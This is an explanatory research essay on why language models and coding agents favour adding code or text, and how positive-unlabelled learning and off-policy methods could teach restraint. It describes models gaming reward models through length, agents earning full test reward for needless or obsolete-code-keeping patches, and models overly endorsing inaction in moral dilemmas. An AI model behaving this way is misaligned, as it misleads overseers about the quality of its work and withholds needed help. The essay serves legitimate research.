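For a model to add things when asked for an improvement, the idea of improving has to be linked to the idea of adding; frequency alone would not be enough. Winter and colleagues tested for this link using word vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarise the contexts in which a word occurs. Words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. They took synonyms of "change" and "improve" from a dictionary and measured how similar each was to "add" and "increase", and to "subtract" and "decrease", on a scale from 0 (no overlap in contexts) to 1 (complete overlap). Every synonym was closer to the words for adding, by an average of 0.05 for words like "change" and 0.08 for words like "improve".

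The researchers also gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, sentences such as "I suggest we change this by" and compared the probabilities of "adding" and "removing" as the next word. "Adding" was more probable, especially when the verb expressed improvement. OpenAI had already tuned this version of GPT-3 to follow instructions, so the result could reflect that tuning as well as the text the model learned from. The word vectors are cleaner evidence because they came from Wikipedia and involved no ratings or rewards. They show that the association is present in text, where a model can learn it. Tests of behaviour are needed to find out whether it is strong enough to affect what a model does to a recipe or a program.

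### Language models and the same puzzles

In *More is More*, Santagata and De Nobili (2024) ran such tests on models of that year. In one, they described a tower of five Lego bricks and a tower of four and asked how to make them the same height using the fewest pieces. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added a brick in all 1,000 runs, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 76% of its valid answers, but Llama 3.1 70B removed one 98% of the time. The request for the fewest pieces arguably favours removal, which leaves eight bricks instead of ten.

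Other tasks gave equally uneven results. When the researchers asked how to improve a soup with five ingredients, three models almost always suggested adding something. With 50 ingredients, suggestions that only added fell to 28% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 3% for Claude and none for Llama. Claude and Llama still mostly proposed adding some ingredients, but removing others as well. When the models revised their own summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo shortened them 98% of the time and Claude 59% of the time, while Mistral 7B usually made them longer.

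In most of these puzzles neither answer is wrong, so a preference for adding does no harm. A more telling test is to make removal the better choice and see whether the model switches. Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on people, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction on additive and subtractive solution strategies*. One task was to make a four-by-four grid symmetrical in as few moves as possible. For half of the participants, removing marks took fewer moves than adding them. The other task was to edit a summary of a news article, with limits on the new length. One version required adding or cutting more than 12 words. In the other, a small cut was enough, but an addition had to be about three times as large.

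The table shows how often people and GPT-4o chose to add.

| | Adding and removing equally efficient | Removing more efficient |
|---|---|---|
| People, grid | 69.1% | 40.3% |
| GPT-4o, grid | 95.6% | 96.3% |
| People, summary | 62.5% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4o, summary | 98.9% | 94.1% |

People switched to removing when it saved effort, but GPT-4o hardly did. In an earlier round of experiments, GPT-4 added more often on the grid task when removal was the shorter route, going from 54% additions to 69%. Over all conditions, GPT-4 added in 71% of its answers, compared with 57% for the people tested alongside it. GPT-4o added in 96% of its answers, compared with 54% for the people in its round.

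Wording also mattered in the summary task. When Uhler and colleagues replaced a neutral verb with "improve", the share of GPT-4's summaries that were longer rose from 76% to 96%, as expected from the link between improving and adding in English. People also reacted to "improve" in the second round of experiments, where the instructions used it four times, but not reliably in the first.

The models were bad at these tasks, which makes their choices harder to interpret. GPT-4 almost never produced a symmetrical grid. GPT-4o's summaries met the length limits less than 10% of the time, so most of its longer summaries were only a little longer. But GPT-4o often solved the grid task correctly, so the researchers could repeat the comparison using only correct answers. GPT-4o added in 95% of its correct answers and people in 47% of theirs, so incompetence does not explain the preference, at least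 on that task.

Training text is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Models from different companies learn from broadly similar collections of web pages, books and code, yet one added a brick every time and another almost never did. GPT-4o also added far more than GPT-4, though the researchers had changed the instructions and the randomness setting between the two rounds. Companies do not publish their training text in full, so differences in the text might still account for some of this. The later stages of training differ more between companies and are the more likely cause. Because all of these models are old and results vary so much between models, the percentages cannot be applied to the models of late 2026.

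### Why answers get longer

Preference training could favour adding by rewarding longer answers. A rater who compares two answers can see at once that one covers more points. Checking whether the extra points are correct or useful takes longer, and an answer gets no visible credit for leaving out something unnecessary. This naturally gives raters a mild preference for longer answers, which training can make much stronger.

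Training on raters' choices can turn a 60% preference for longer answers into a near-certainty in the model. Developers usually train a reward model on the assumption that raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r is an answer's score. If raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, or at odds of 1.5 to 1, the reward model learns to score the longer answer higher by the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.4. Developers then train the language model to earn higher scores, with a penalty of weight β that keeps it close to the model they started from. At the optimum, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β). With β = 0.1, a common choice, the odds of the longer answer grow by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so a model that was equally likely to write either answer now writes the longer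 one 98% of the time. Real training stops short of this optimum, and differences in quality often outweigh length.

Experiments with real reward models support this. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three settings and found that most of the gain in reward came from longer answers. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning. They traced the problem mainly to the reward models, which had learned from the preference data to use length as a shortcut.

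Language models that act as judges share the preference. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, used a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Telling GPT-4 Turbo itself to be as detailed as possible raised its win rate from 50% to 64%, and telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 23%. Estimating what the win rate would have been if both answers had the same length narrowed the range to between 42% and 52%. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, also corrected for length in training. They added a length penalty to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which stopped answers from growing while keeping the improvement in quality. Developers have known about the problem since then, so its size in current models may be quite different.

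This explains wordy prose better than it explains bloated patches. GPT-3.5 Turbo shortened nearly all of its own summaries despite preference training, so a preference for length in one task does not always extend to another. In the blind comparisons by Zhu and colleagues, programmers who read the repairs closely nearly always found the smaller one easier to review. The researchers did not ask which repair was better overall, and a hurried rater comparing two working functions might well reward the one with more input checks. But if raters of code judge as those programmers did, preference training should make patches smaller.

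### When every task needs a patch

In reinforcement learning on coding tasks, the reward comes from tests instead of raters and is usually 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Every task in the usual collections needs a change, so an empty patch always earns 0.

A common training method has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. Three attempts pass, four are failed edits and one is an empty patch, so the average is 0.375. Training makes the passing attempts more probable, in proportion to their advantage of 0.625, and makes the failed edits and the empty patch less probable, in proportion to their shortfall of 0.375. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, and training does not make the empty patch less probable. The pressure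 against doing nothing therefore comes from tasks that the agent can sometimes solve.

Let p be the probability that the agent edits the code on a task and s the probability that an edit succeeds. The expected reward is ps, which is highest at p = 1 however small s is. Failed edits aren't penalized, so even an agent with a 1% chance of success maximizes its expected reward by always editing.

Adding stale bug reports to the training tasks does not help by itself, because their tests pass with or without a harmless edit, so editing and doing nothing both earn 1. If a share q of the tasks are stale, the agent edits with probability p, and an edit fixes a real bug with probability s, the expected reward is (1 − q)ps + q, which is still highest at p = 1. The reward also has to treat a needless edit as a failure, which changes the expected reward to (1 − q)ps + q(1 − p). An agent that cannot tell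 stale reports from live ones then does best to edit everything if (1 − q)s > q, and nothing if (1 − q)s < q. With s = 0.5, the switch comes when a third of the tasks are stale. Below that share, the agent still makes every needless edit, and above it, the agent leaves every real bug unfixed. Only an agent that checks whether the bug exists can earn the reward on both kinds of task.

This explanation fits needless patches well, because the reward actively encourages them, but it fits bloated patches less well. Such a reward doesn't penalize extra lines, but they increase it only if they help to pass a test. An agent cannot see the final tests, so an additional check might occasionally help. More often, the reward probably leaves the model's existing habits unchanged.

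The way models avoid deletions supports this. Ebrahimi and colleagues had a language model sort 2,358 model-written patches by how they treated the code that the developers removed. In 29% of them, the patch kept the old code and added a condition or a bypass around it, a pattern the paper calls Guard-and-Go. In one example, the developers deleted an obsolete assignment, and the model kept it in an "else" branch. Keeping the old code can look safer because it still runs for every case that nobody complained about. Most patches of both kinds passed the tests, but the rate was 72% for Guard-and-Go patches and 85% for those that removed or replaced the old code. The two groups come from different mixtures of tasks, so this does not prove that deleting is safer, but it gives no sign that adding a guard makes a patch more likely to pass.

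To see how much the tests miss, Ebrahimi and colleagues took 34 tasks in which deletions made up at least a quarter of the developers' patch and added a check that fails if a particular piece of old code is still there. They ran four newer models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Of 136 attempts, 86 passed the original tests and 57 also passed the new check, so a third of the accepted patches had kept code that the developers removed. Some of those patches may be valid alternatives. The share would also be lower across ordinary tasks, because the researchers chose these tasks for their deletions. Even so, a model trained on the original tests would have earned full reward for all 86.

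People also learn from what has worked. Juvrud and colleagues had participants play a computer game in which some opened a door by putting the right block on a platform and others by taking the right block off. After six rounds they reached a room where either method worked, and they tended to use the one they had practised, even when that was removing a block.

### How to tell the explanations apart

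Each of the three explanations implies that the preference appears at a different stage of training. A developer could test one model as a base model, which has only learned to continue text, again after instruction and preference tuning, and again after reinforcement learning on coding tasks. If the preference comes from the training text, the base model should already over-edit. If it comes from raters, over-editing should increase sharply with preference tuning, in prose as well as code. If it comes from rewards, needless patches should become more common after reinforcement learning, mainly on tasks that resemble the training tasks.

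The base model is the hardest to test because it does not reliably follow requests. Researchers could show it a few bug reports with their fixes and let it continue, but the size of those fixes would influence the size of the one it writes. They could instead compare the probabilities it gives to a small patch and a large one, but this favors the small patch. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so length alone nearly always makes a longer patch less probable.

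Changing the training would give stronger evidence than comparing stages. A developer could train two copies of a model with reinforcement learning, one on tasks that all need a patch and the other on a mix that includes some stale reports and counts needless edits as failures. Gloaguen and colleagues attributed the needless edits on FixedBench to the training tasks but did not run this experiment. In the closest result, Ebrahimi and colleagues added a small number of deletion examples to the later training of a 7-billion-parameter model, and it avoided deletions less. This shows that the mix of examples matters, but it does not prove that a shortage of deletion examples caused the avoidance, since adding them could help even if the cause was something else.

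Adding a sentence to the prompt that permits an agent to change nothing, or asks it to preserve the original code, considerably reduces unnecessary changes. Reminding people that removal was free had a similar effect in the Lego experiment. This suggests that adding is a default models learn in training, and that they can still hold back when prompted.

### Inaction in moral dilemmas

Models do not always favour action. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave several language models and a representative sample of 285 Americans a set of 22 dilemmas. Some involved a choice between following a rule and achieving a better overall outcome, such as whether to harm one person to save several. People tend to judge harmful actions more severely than equally harmful failures to act, which psychologists call omission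 bias. The models showed this bias more strongly than the people did and usually endorsed doing nothing.

Part of this was a bias towards the word "no". In a second study, most models tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. That answer recommends inaction when the question is whether to act, but it recommends acting when the question is whether to refrain. The preference for inaction remained as a separate effect, and both biases appeared again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

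Cheung and colleagues then compared models with and without fine-tuning, a comparison still missing for the preference for adding. They concluded that the biases probably come from fine-tuning models to be chatbots. This stage often includes training to refuse harmful requests, and a model trained to be careful about endorsing harm may also be cautious in dilemmas where doing nothing is worse. Fine-tuning can therefore push a model towards inaction in one kind of task while reinforcement learning pushes it towards action in another.

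People show a similar split. Meyvis and Yoon (2021) point out in *Adding is favoured over subtracting in problem solving* that when people imagine how a situation could have turned out differently, they more often undo something they did than add something they failed to do. The habit of keeping old code may also come partly from caution. A model that wraps an obsolete line in a condition adds code but avoids destroying anything, so a reluctance to destroy would produce the same patch as a preference for adding.

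## What can be learned from positive examples alone?

A developer who wants to correct a model's preference for acting needs evidence of where acting is wrong. Merged patches provide none, because the rule "always patch" fits all of them. So does "patch everything except spelling mistakes", if none of the patches corrects a spelling mistake. A patch counts against any rule that would have left its bug report alone, but no number of patches can show that a rule acts too often. Mathematicians have studied this problem since the 1960s, mostly for sentences rather than actions, and their results show what a learner needs besides positive examples.

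### Gold's theorem

E. Mark Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967) treats a language as a set of sentences. A learner sees sentences from an unknown language one at a time and guesses the language after each one. The sentences may come in any order and may repeat, as long as every sentence of the language appears eventually. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes. Gold proved that for many collections of possible languages, no learner can succeed on every language in the collection.

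The set to be learned could also be the bug reports that a team would patch. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, sets out the logic of Gold's proof, which also applies to this set. If the kinds of bug report are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, then under rule n the team patches kinds 1 to n and leaves the rest alone. Under one further rule, the team patches every kind.

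An opponent now chooses the examples, showing patches for kind 1 until the learner settles on rule 1, then adding patches for kind 2 until it settles on rule 2, and so on. If the learner always follows, it keeps changing its guess forever and never learns the rule of a team that patches everything, even though it sees exactly what that team would produce. If the learner stops following, the opponent keeps showing the same kinds of patch, and the learner fails on one of the limited rules.

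The task becomes easy if the record also lists the reports the team left alone. The learner can guess "patch everything" until the first such report appears, and from then on guess the limited rule that ends at the highest kind patched so far. Gold showed that positive and negative examples together are enough to learn any collection of rules that can be listed, even an infinite one.

Johnson points out that the theorem, which people often overstate, concerns collections of languages, and that a collection in which no two languages share a sentence is trivially learnable from positive examples. If a developer knows that a team patches either only crashes or only display faults, one recorded patch shows which. The difficulty arises when one rule allows everything that another allows, as "always act" does for every other rule. Johnson also stresses that the theorem applies to every learner,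 whatever its memory or built-in biases. A larger model is therefore still subject to it, but a developer can avoid the problem by narrowing the set of rules that the model has to choose between.

### Staying safe without knowing the boundary

A learner may not need the exact rule. In 2024 Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that, for any list of infinite languages, positive examples are enough for a learner that only has to produce new sentences of the language. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) explains that such a learner can stay inside some safe part of the language, whereas identifying the language means finding its whole boundary. An agent could similarly act only in cases that every plausible rule would allow.

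A model that learns only from positive examples can avoid invalid output by covering less of the valid output. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) observe that a model whose only output is "I am a language model" never states a falsehood. They prove that for most collections of languages, a broad class of models that includes next-word predictors cannot learn from positive examples both to avoid invalid sentences and to cover all the valid ones. With negative examples as well, a learner can do both for any list of languages. For a coding agent, invalid output corresponds to making needless patches, and missing coverage corresponds to abstaining when a patch is needed. Positive examples alone can train an agent that is too timid or one that is too active, but in most cases they are not enough to teach it exactly when to act.

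Checking an agent from outside is just as hard. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) studied a detector that is given correct statements, can examine a model's outputs, and must decide whether the model ever produces something false. They proved that correct statements alone are enough only where Gold's learner could identify the language. Adding labelled false statements again makes detection possible for every list of languages. A monitor trained only on merged patches would have the same difficulty telling whether an agent ever patches what it should leave alone.

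These are all worst-case results for unlimited data, so they don't predict how often a particular model will go wrong. They do show that the learner needs information beyond positive examples, and one way to get it is to ask questions. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit with Noise* (2026) considers a learner that may ask a fixed number of times whether a given string belongs to the language. If there are finitely many candidate languages, the learner can pick a string that one candidate contains and another lacks, so every answer eliminates at least one candidate. A developer with 20 candidate rules for when to patch would need at most 19 such questions, if the right rule is among them.

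*Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (2026) describes a collection of languages for which a learner can settle on valid output from positive examples alone, but cannot certify that it has, even if it can ask questions. Similarly, an agent might have learned where to stop without anyone being able to confirm it.

### Counting mistakes that nobody labelled

Answers and labelled negatives take effort to collect. A developer may find it easier to gather situations with no record of what anyone did. Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning trains a classifier from confirmed positive examples and a set like this, which mixes positives and negatives.

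In the example of 100 bug reports, 80 of which are live, a developer can work out how often a model patches stale reports without identifying any of them. The developer has a sample of reports known to be live and the full list of 100 without labels. The model chooses "patch" for 95% of the known live reports and 85% of the full list. It must therefore patch about 76 of the 80 live reports, so the other nine of its 85 patches are for stale reports. That is 45% of the 20 stale reports.

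In general, let P be the positives (live reports), N the negatives (stale reports) and U the unlabelled set. Let R⁰ be the share of a set that the model marks "act", and let η be the class prior, the share of positives in U. The unlabelled set is a mixture, so

R⁰(U) = ηR⁰(P) + (1 − η)R⁰(N).

Moving one term across gives the central identity of PU learning:

(1 − η)R⁰(N) = R⁰(U) − ηR⁰(P).

Every term on the right can be measured without labelled negatives, as long as η is known. The total error is the share of reports patched needlessly plus the share that are live but wrongly left alone, η(1 − R⁰(P)). Here that is 9 needless patches and 4 missed bugs, or 13 errors per 100 reports. Training can now aim to reduce this total. A rule that always patches makes no mistakes on the known live reports, so training on those alone would never correct it. The PU formula correctly gives its total error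 as 20 per 100.

The estimate depends heavily on η. The table keeps the model's measured behaviour fixed and changes only the assumed share of live reports.

| Assumed η | Estimated share of stale reports patched |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 62% |
| 0.80 | 45% |
| 0.88 | 12% |
| 0.90 | −5% |

A developer who believes that 88 of the 100 reports are live would conclude that the model is fairly restrained, while one who believes that 70 are live would conclude that it patches most stale reports. A live share of 0.90 gives a negative figure, which is impossible, so 0.90 must be too high if the two measured rates are accurate. The measurements cannot determine which value below about 0.89 is right.

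### Finding the share of positives

The unlabelled data alone usually don't reveal η. Bekker and Davis (2018) explain in their survey, *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, that an example may lack a label because it is negative or because it is positive and nobody recorded it. Suppose 40 of the 100 reports in a tracker have a linked patch. The number of patches would be the same if only 40 reports were live and the team had patched them all, or if 80 were live and the team had patched half of them.

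One way to estimate η is to find a group of reports that are certainly live. Suppose ten reports come with a script that still crashes the program, and the team has patched five of them. If the team patches other live reports at the same rate, 40 patches imply about 80 live reports. This estimate would be rough with only ten reports in the group. Bekker and Davis call such a group an anchor set, and they list weaker assumptions that also determine η. The weakest requires that the negatives, here the stale reports, are not a mixture containing the whole range of positives. If reports that look just like live ones were common among the stale reports, the estimate of η would be too high.

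Going from five patches in ten to half of all live reports assumes, as most PU methods do, that positives enter the record at random. Every live report then has the same chance c of receiving a recorded patch, whatever it describes. Elkan and Noto built a simple method on this assumption in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*. A developer trains an ordinary classifier to predict which reports have patches and divides its output by c. If c is 0.5 and the classifier gives a report a 40% chance of having a patch, the report has an 80% chance of being live. Even if c is unknown, the classifier ranks reports correctly from most to least likely to be live, but the developer can't tell which score should separate reports to patch from reports to leave alone.

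### When easy cases enter the record first

Teams patch a bug with a clear description and a one-line fix sooner than one that appears only under heavy load, so the bugs they fix are not a random sample. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, report a similar selection bias in most positive-unlabeled (PU) data, for instance because the recorded positives are easier to obtain or more obviously positive.

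The bias makes a model look more restrained than it is. Suppose 40 of the 80 live reports are easy and 40 are hard, and the developer's sample of known live reports contains only easy ones. The model patches 38 of the easy reports and 34 of the hard ones, or 72 in total. It still patches 85 of all 100 reports, so the other 13 are stale, which is 65% of the 20 stale reports. But the developer sees only the 95% rate on easy reports and again calculates that the model patches 45% of stale reports.

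In training, the same bias makes the model abstain too often. Hard live reports appear only in the unlabelled set, never among the known positives, so the training method treats them the same as stale ones. The model learns to leave difficult bugs alone, and the developer's estimate of its error falls as a result.

If the developer knows how likely each kind of live report is to get a patch, it can weight the patches to compensate. A patch for a kind that the team fixes one time in four can count as four patches. Bekker and colleagues developed a method of this type, along with a version for cases where the selection process is not fully known. The second version needs further assumptions, because a hard bug that the team ignored and a stale report that it rightly closed can look alike in the tracker. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* describes the problem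 as particularly challenging and criticises some existing assumptions as too restrictive.

### Why a flexible model can defeat the estimate

The PU formula subtracts one measured quantity from another, so a model with enough parameters to memorise its training data can push the estimate below zero. It could learn to mark every report in the known live sample "patch" and every report in the unlabelled list "leave alone". With η = 0.8, the estimated share of stale reports patched would then be (0 − 0.8)/0.2, or −400%. Training to minimise the estimate pushes the model toward this impossible result.

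*Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) corrects this by using the fact that a true error rate cannot be negative. It replaces R⁰(U) − ηR⁰(P) with zero whenever the difference is negative. Training uses small batches of data, and the method allows a slightly negative value in each batch. If the value falls further, the next training step pushes the estimate back up.

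The researchers illustrated the problem by training a neural network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits. Without the correction, the network's error on new digits was at first lower than that of a network trained on 100 even and 50 odd labelled digits, but ended higher. With the correction, it ended lowest of the three. The correction stops the model from pushing its estimated error below zero by memorising the training data, but it doesn't reveal a wrong η or a biased sample, since either can still produce a plausible positive estimate.

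PU learning is also a costly substitute for labelled negatives when most cases are positive. Kiryo and colleagues give a condition under which PU learning has a tighter guarantee on its error than ordinary training with labels of both kinds:

η/√n_P + 1/√n_U < (1 − η)/√n_N,

where n_P, n_U and n_N are the numbers of positive, unlabelled and negative examples. With η = 0.8, 8,000 known live reports and 10,000 unlabelled ones, the condition holds only if the developer has fewer than about 112 labelled stale reports. The comparison is between guarantees that assume a fairly simple model, so it is at best a rough guide for large neural networks. Still, it suggests that a developer with thousands of patches might do well to spend a few days labelling stale reports. The developer could also manufacture them as the makers of FixedBench did, although real stale reports may be less tidy.

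### What the unlabelled set has to contain

Learning from positive and unlabelled data (PU learning) can teach restraint only if the unlabelled set includes situations in which nobody acted. Suppose a developer has only merged patches and uses their reports as both the positive set and the unlabelled set. The model then marks the same share of both as "patch", say 95%. If η, the assumed share of live reports in the unlabelled set, is 0.8, the identity puts the share of stale reports marked "patch" at (0.95 − 0.8 × 0.95)/0.2, which is also 0.95. The developer has in effect assumed that the model treats stale reports as it treats live ones. For any η above one half, the estimated total error is then lowest if the model patches everything.

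A full issue tracker includes reports that ended without a patch, which a record of patches alone leaves out. The developer could use these reports directly as negatives if the team had patched every live report and linked every patch, because the remaining reports would all be stale. In practice, a report without a linked patch may be stale, or it may describe a live bug that nobody has worked on yet or that someone fixed in a commit without mentioning the report. Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning is designed for this sort of mixture.

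The developer also has to reconstruct what was known when the decision was made. A closed report often ends with a comment that the bug is already fixed, and a classifier that reads this comment doesn't learn how to check for itself. The state of the code matters even more, because a fix makes the same report out of date. Each example should therefore pair the report's original text with the code as it stood at the time of the decision. Even then, the tracker covers only problems that people reported, so it omits the functions that a programmer read and decided not to change.

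### PU learning from demonstrations

Robotics researchers have used PU learning on a related problem. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a second model called a discriminator learns to tell a demonstrator's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent receives a reward when the discriminator mistakes its behaviour for the demonstrator's. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, pointed out that the discriminator learns to mark all the agent's attempts as negative, even as the agent improves and some of them succeed. The discriminator then begins to rely on irrelevant details of the scene to tell these attempts from the demonstrations. Xu and Denil instead treated the demonstrations as known successes and the agent's attempts as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures.

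They tested the idea in simulation on a two-legged walker and on a robot arm that had to lift a banana-shaped object or stack one cube on another. The discriminator worked from camera images, with 50 demonstrations each for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking. Every method learned to walk almost as well as the demonstrator. On lifting, the PU version came close to the demonstrator and learned much faster than GAIL. On stacking, it beat GAIL by a wide margin but fell short of the demonstrator. GAIL's discriminator increasingly classified demonstrations it had not seen in training as failures, while the PU version's discriminator classified all of them as successes.

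The choice of η mattered here too. On the lifting task, the discriminator classified every attempt as a failure when η was low and as a success when it was high, and 0.5 worked best. The correct value should rise as the agent improves, but Xu and Denil kept η constant during training and chose it by trying several values.

In *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) applied PU learning to stored recordings, without letting the agent try anything new. Their method learns a reward model from a few demonstrations and a large unlabelled set, uses it to fill in missing rewards, and then trains a policy by offline reinforcement learning. They tested it on four simulated robot-arm tasks with 8,000 episodes each, using between 161 and 298 successful episodes per task as demonstrations. The method earned 20% to 100% more reward than behaviour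 cloning. On nine other control tasks, it did best on five, about as well as cloning on three and worse on one.

The benefit of the positive-unlabeled (PU) method was clearest when the researchers added bad data. When they doubled the recordings of a walking task by adding episodes from poor policies, the score of a policy cloned from all the data fell from 396 to 248, while the PU method's score hardly changed (829 before and 836 after). On two other tasks, however, the PU method's score fell by 13% and 27%.

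Żołna and colleagues set η to 0.5 throughout, even on the nine control tasks, where they counted only the best fifth of episodes as positive. The method still worked, which suggests that a reward model can be useful even with a poor estimate of η. This is probably because the later training depends more on how the model ranks actions than on their exact scores. An agent deciding whether to patch a report also needs a threshold, and an error in η matters more there.

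Neither study taught restraint, because every task required movement. An arm that stayed still for a whole episode would have failed, and a good reward model would have learned to penalise it. PU learning separates whatever the positives represent from everything else. If the positives are successes at tasks that all require action, it will discourage no-ops, as a fail-to-pass test does. It can teach an agent when to hold back only if the positives are situations that called for action and the unlabelled set includes some that did not.

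Later work changes which data count as unlabelled. *Skill-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Acceleration from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (Zhang and Guo, 2024) uses PU learning to pick out useful short sequences of actions from a large, easily gathered collection of general recordings. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Du and Xu, 2023) treats the demonstrations themselves as unlabelled, on the grounds that only an unknown fraction of them are good. That assumption fits merged patches quite well. The maintainers who wrote FrontierCode's reference solutions departed from the merged patch in most tasks, so a developer shouldn't assume every merged patch is a good example of how much to change.

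All four studies used simulated bodies and robot arms, and none involved a language-model agent. The closest equivalent for a coding agent would be a classifier that reads a report, inspects the code and estimates whether a change is needed. A developer could use it as a check before the agent starts editing, or as part of the reward during training.

### What people could have done but did not

A developer without an unlabelled set can make assumptions about the demonstrator instead. If a person had a good reason to do something, had many chances and never did it, there was probably a reason against it. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) turns this reasoning into an algorithm. The algorithm starts from a known goal, such as reaching a door quickly, and assumes that the demonstrator chooses each permitted route with a probability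 proportional to e^r, where r is the route's reward. Forbidding some routes therefore makes the rest more probable. The algorithm looks for the prohibition that makes the demonstrations most probable, which is the one that rules out the untaken routes with the highest combined probability. It adds that prohibition and repeats the search until another one would make the demonstrations only slightly more probable. Scobee and Sastry tested it on simulated behaviour and on recordings of people walking around an obstacle.

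An action's absence from demonstrations is stronger evidence that it was forbidden when the demonstrator had more temptation and more opportunities to take it. Suppose that, without a prohibition, a demonstrator would have taken the action with probability q on each of n separate occasions, but never did. The demonstrations are then 1/(1 − q)ⁿ times as probable if the action was forbidden as if it was allowed.

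| Chance of the action on each occasion if allowed | Factor in favour of a prohibition after 10 occasions |
|---|---|
| 70% | about 169,000 |
| 10% | 2.9 |
| 1% | 1.1 |
| 0%, because the chance never arose | 1 |

The absence of an action is strong evidence in the first row but no evidence in the last. A collection of merged patches belongs in the last row for stale reports, because it does not show that the team ever had the chance to patch those reports.

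A record of actions may not be necessary. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that infers preferences from a single look at a place where people have been living or working. In the main example, a vase stands on the shortest path across a room. If the person who uses the room did not care about the vase, it would probably be broken by now, so a robot that finds it intact infers that it should go around the vase. The algorithm considers the possible pasts that could have led to the present state and finds which preferences make that state most probable. In another version of the room, the vase stands well away from any useful path. It would have survived whether or not anyone cared, so the algorithm learns nothing about it. The researchers used small simulated worlds and supplied both the rules of the world and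 the list of features that a person might care about.

Software projects contain similar evidence. An odd-looking setting that has survived 50 edits to its file is probably there for a reason, but its survival shows very little if nobody has opened the file in six years. Merged patches are also useful here, although they don't help with stale reports. When a programmer corrects one line and leaves an untidy function just below it alone, the patch and the surrounding code together show a change the programmer could easily have made but didn't. Such patches can therefore teach a model to keep its fixes small, even though none of them is an example of doing nothing.

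But a programmer may think someone should rewrite the untidy function and still leave it alone because of a deadline, or because reviewers dislike unrelated changes. An algorithm that ignores these costs will wrongly infer that the programmer wanted to preserve the code. People also often fail to think of deletion, as in the Lego experiment. If an algorithm assumes that the demonstrator considered every possible action, it will interpret each overlooked deletion as a decision to keep the code. A model trained on those inferences would become even more reluctant to delete.

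## What can logged outcomes say about an action nobody took?

Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning and constraint inference both start from records of what people chose. Many systems also record how each choice turned out. A shopping site, for example, stores who visited, which product it recommended and whether the visitor bought it. A software team could keep a similar log for a coding agent. Each entry would contain the situation (a bug report and the code at the time), the action the agent took, and a reward (a maintainer's rating, from 0 to 1, of the outcome a month later). It would not contain rewards for the other actions the agent could have taken.

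Suppose the agent wrote a patch for every one of the 10,000 reports it received, of which 8,000 described live bugs and 2,000 were stale. The table gives the true average reward of each choice, but the team's log contains only the rewards for patching.

| | Patch | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Live reports (8,000) | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Stale reports (2,000) | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The agent averaged 0.72. If it had left the stale reports alone, it would have averaged 0.82, but the team cannot know this. Even if the team can tell which reports were stale, it knows only that leaving each one alone would have scored between 0 and 1, so the average could have been anywhere from 0.64 to 0.84. Logging another million patches would not narrow this range. Because the range includes 0.72, the team cannot tell from the log whether restraint would have helped.

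### Reweighting the log

Researchers call this setting, with one situation, one action and one reward at a time, a contextual bandit. The usual way to estimate how a new policy π would have done from an old policy's log is inverse propensity scoring (IPS). The propensity π₀(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the logging policy π₀, which produced the log, took action aᵢ in situation sᵢ. For n entries with rewards rᵢ, the estimate is

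V(π) = (1/n) Σ [π(aᵢ | sᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | sᵢ)] rᵢ.

If the old policy took an action one time in 50 and the new policy would always take it, each recorded case of it counts 50 times. The estimate is correct on average as long as the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one would take. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) studies what happens when this condition, known as full support, fails.

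Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) fails for the agent that always patched. The agent's propensity for a no-op is zero, so the weight of a no-op would be 1/0, which is undefined. A program that applies the formula will not report an error, because it only computes weights for logged actions, all of which are patches. To evaluate a policy that leaves everything alone, it gives each patch a weight of zero and estimates the policy's value as zero. As Sachdeva and colleagues point out, IPS in effect assigns a reward of 0 to every unlogged action.

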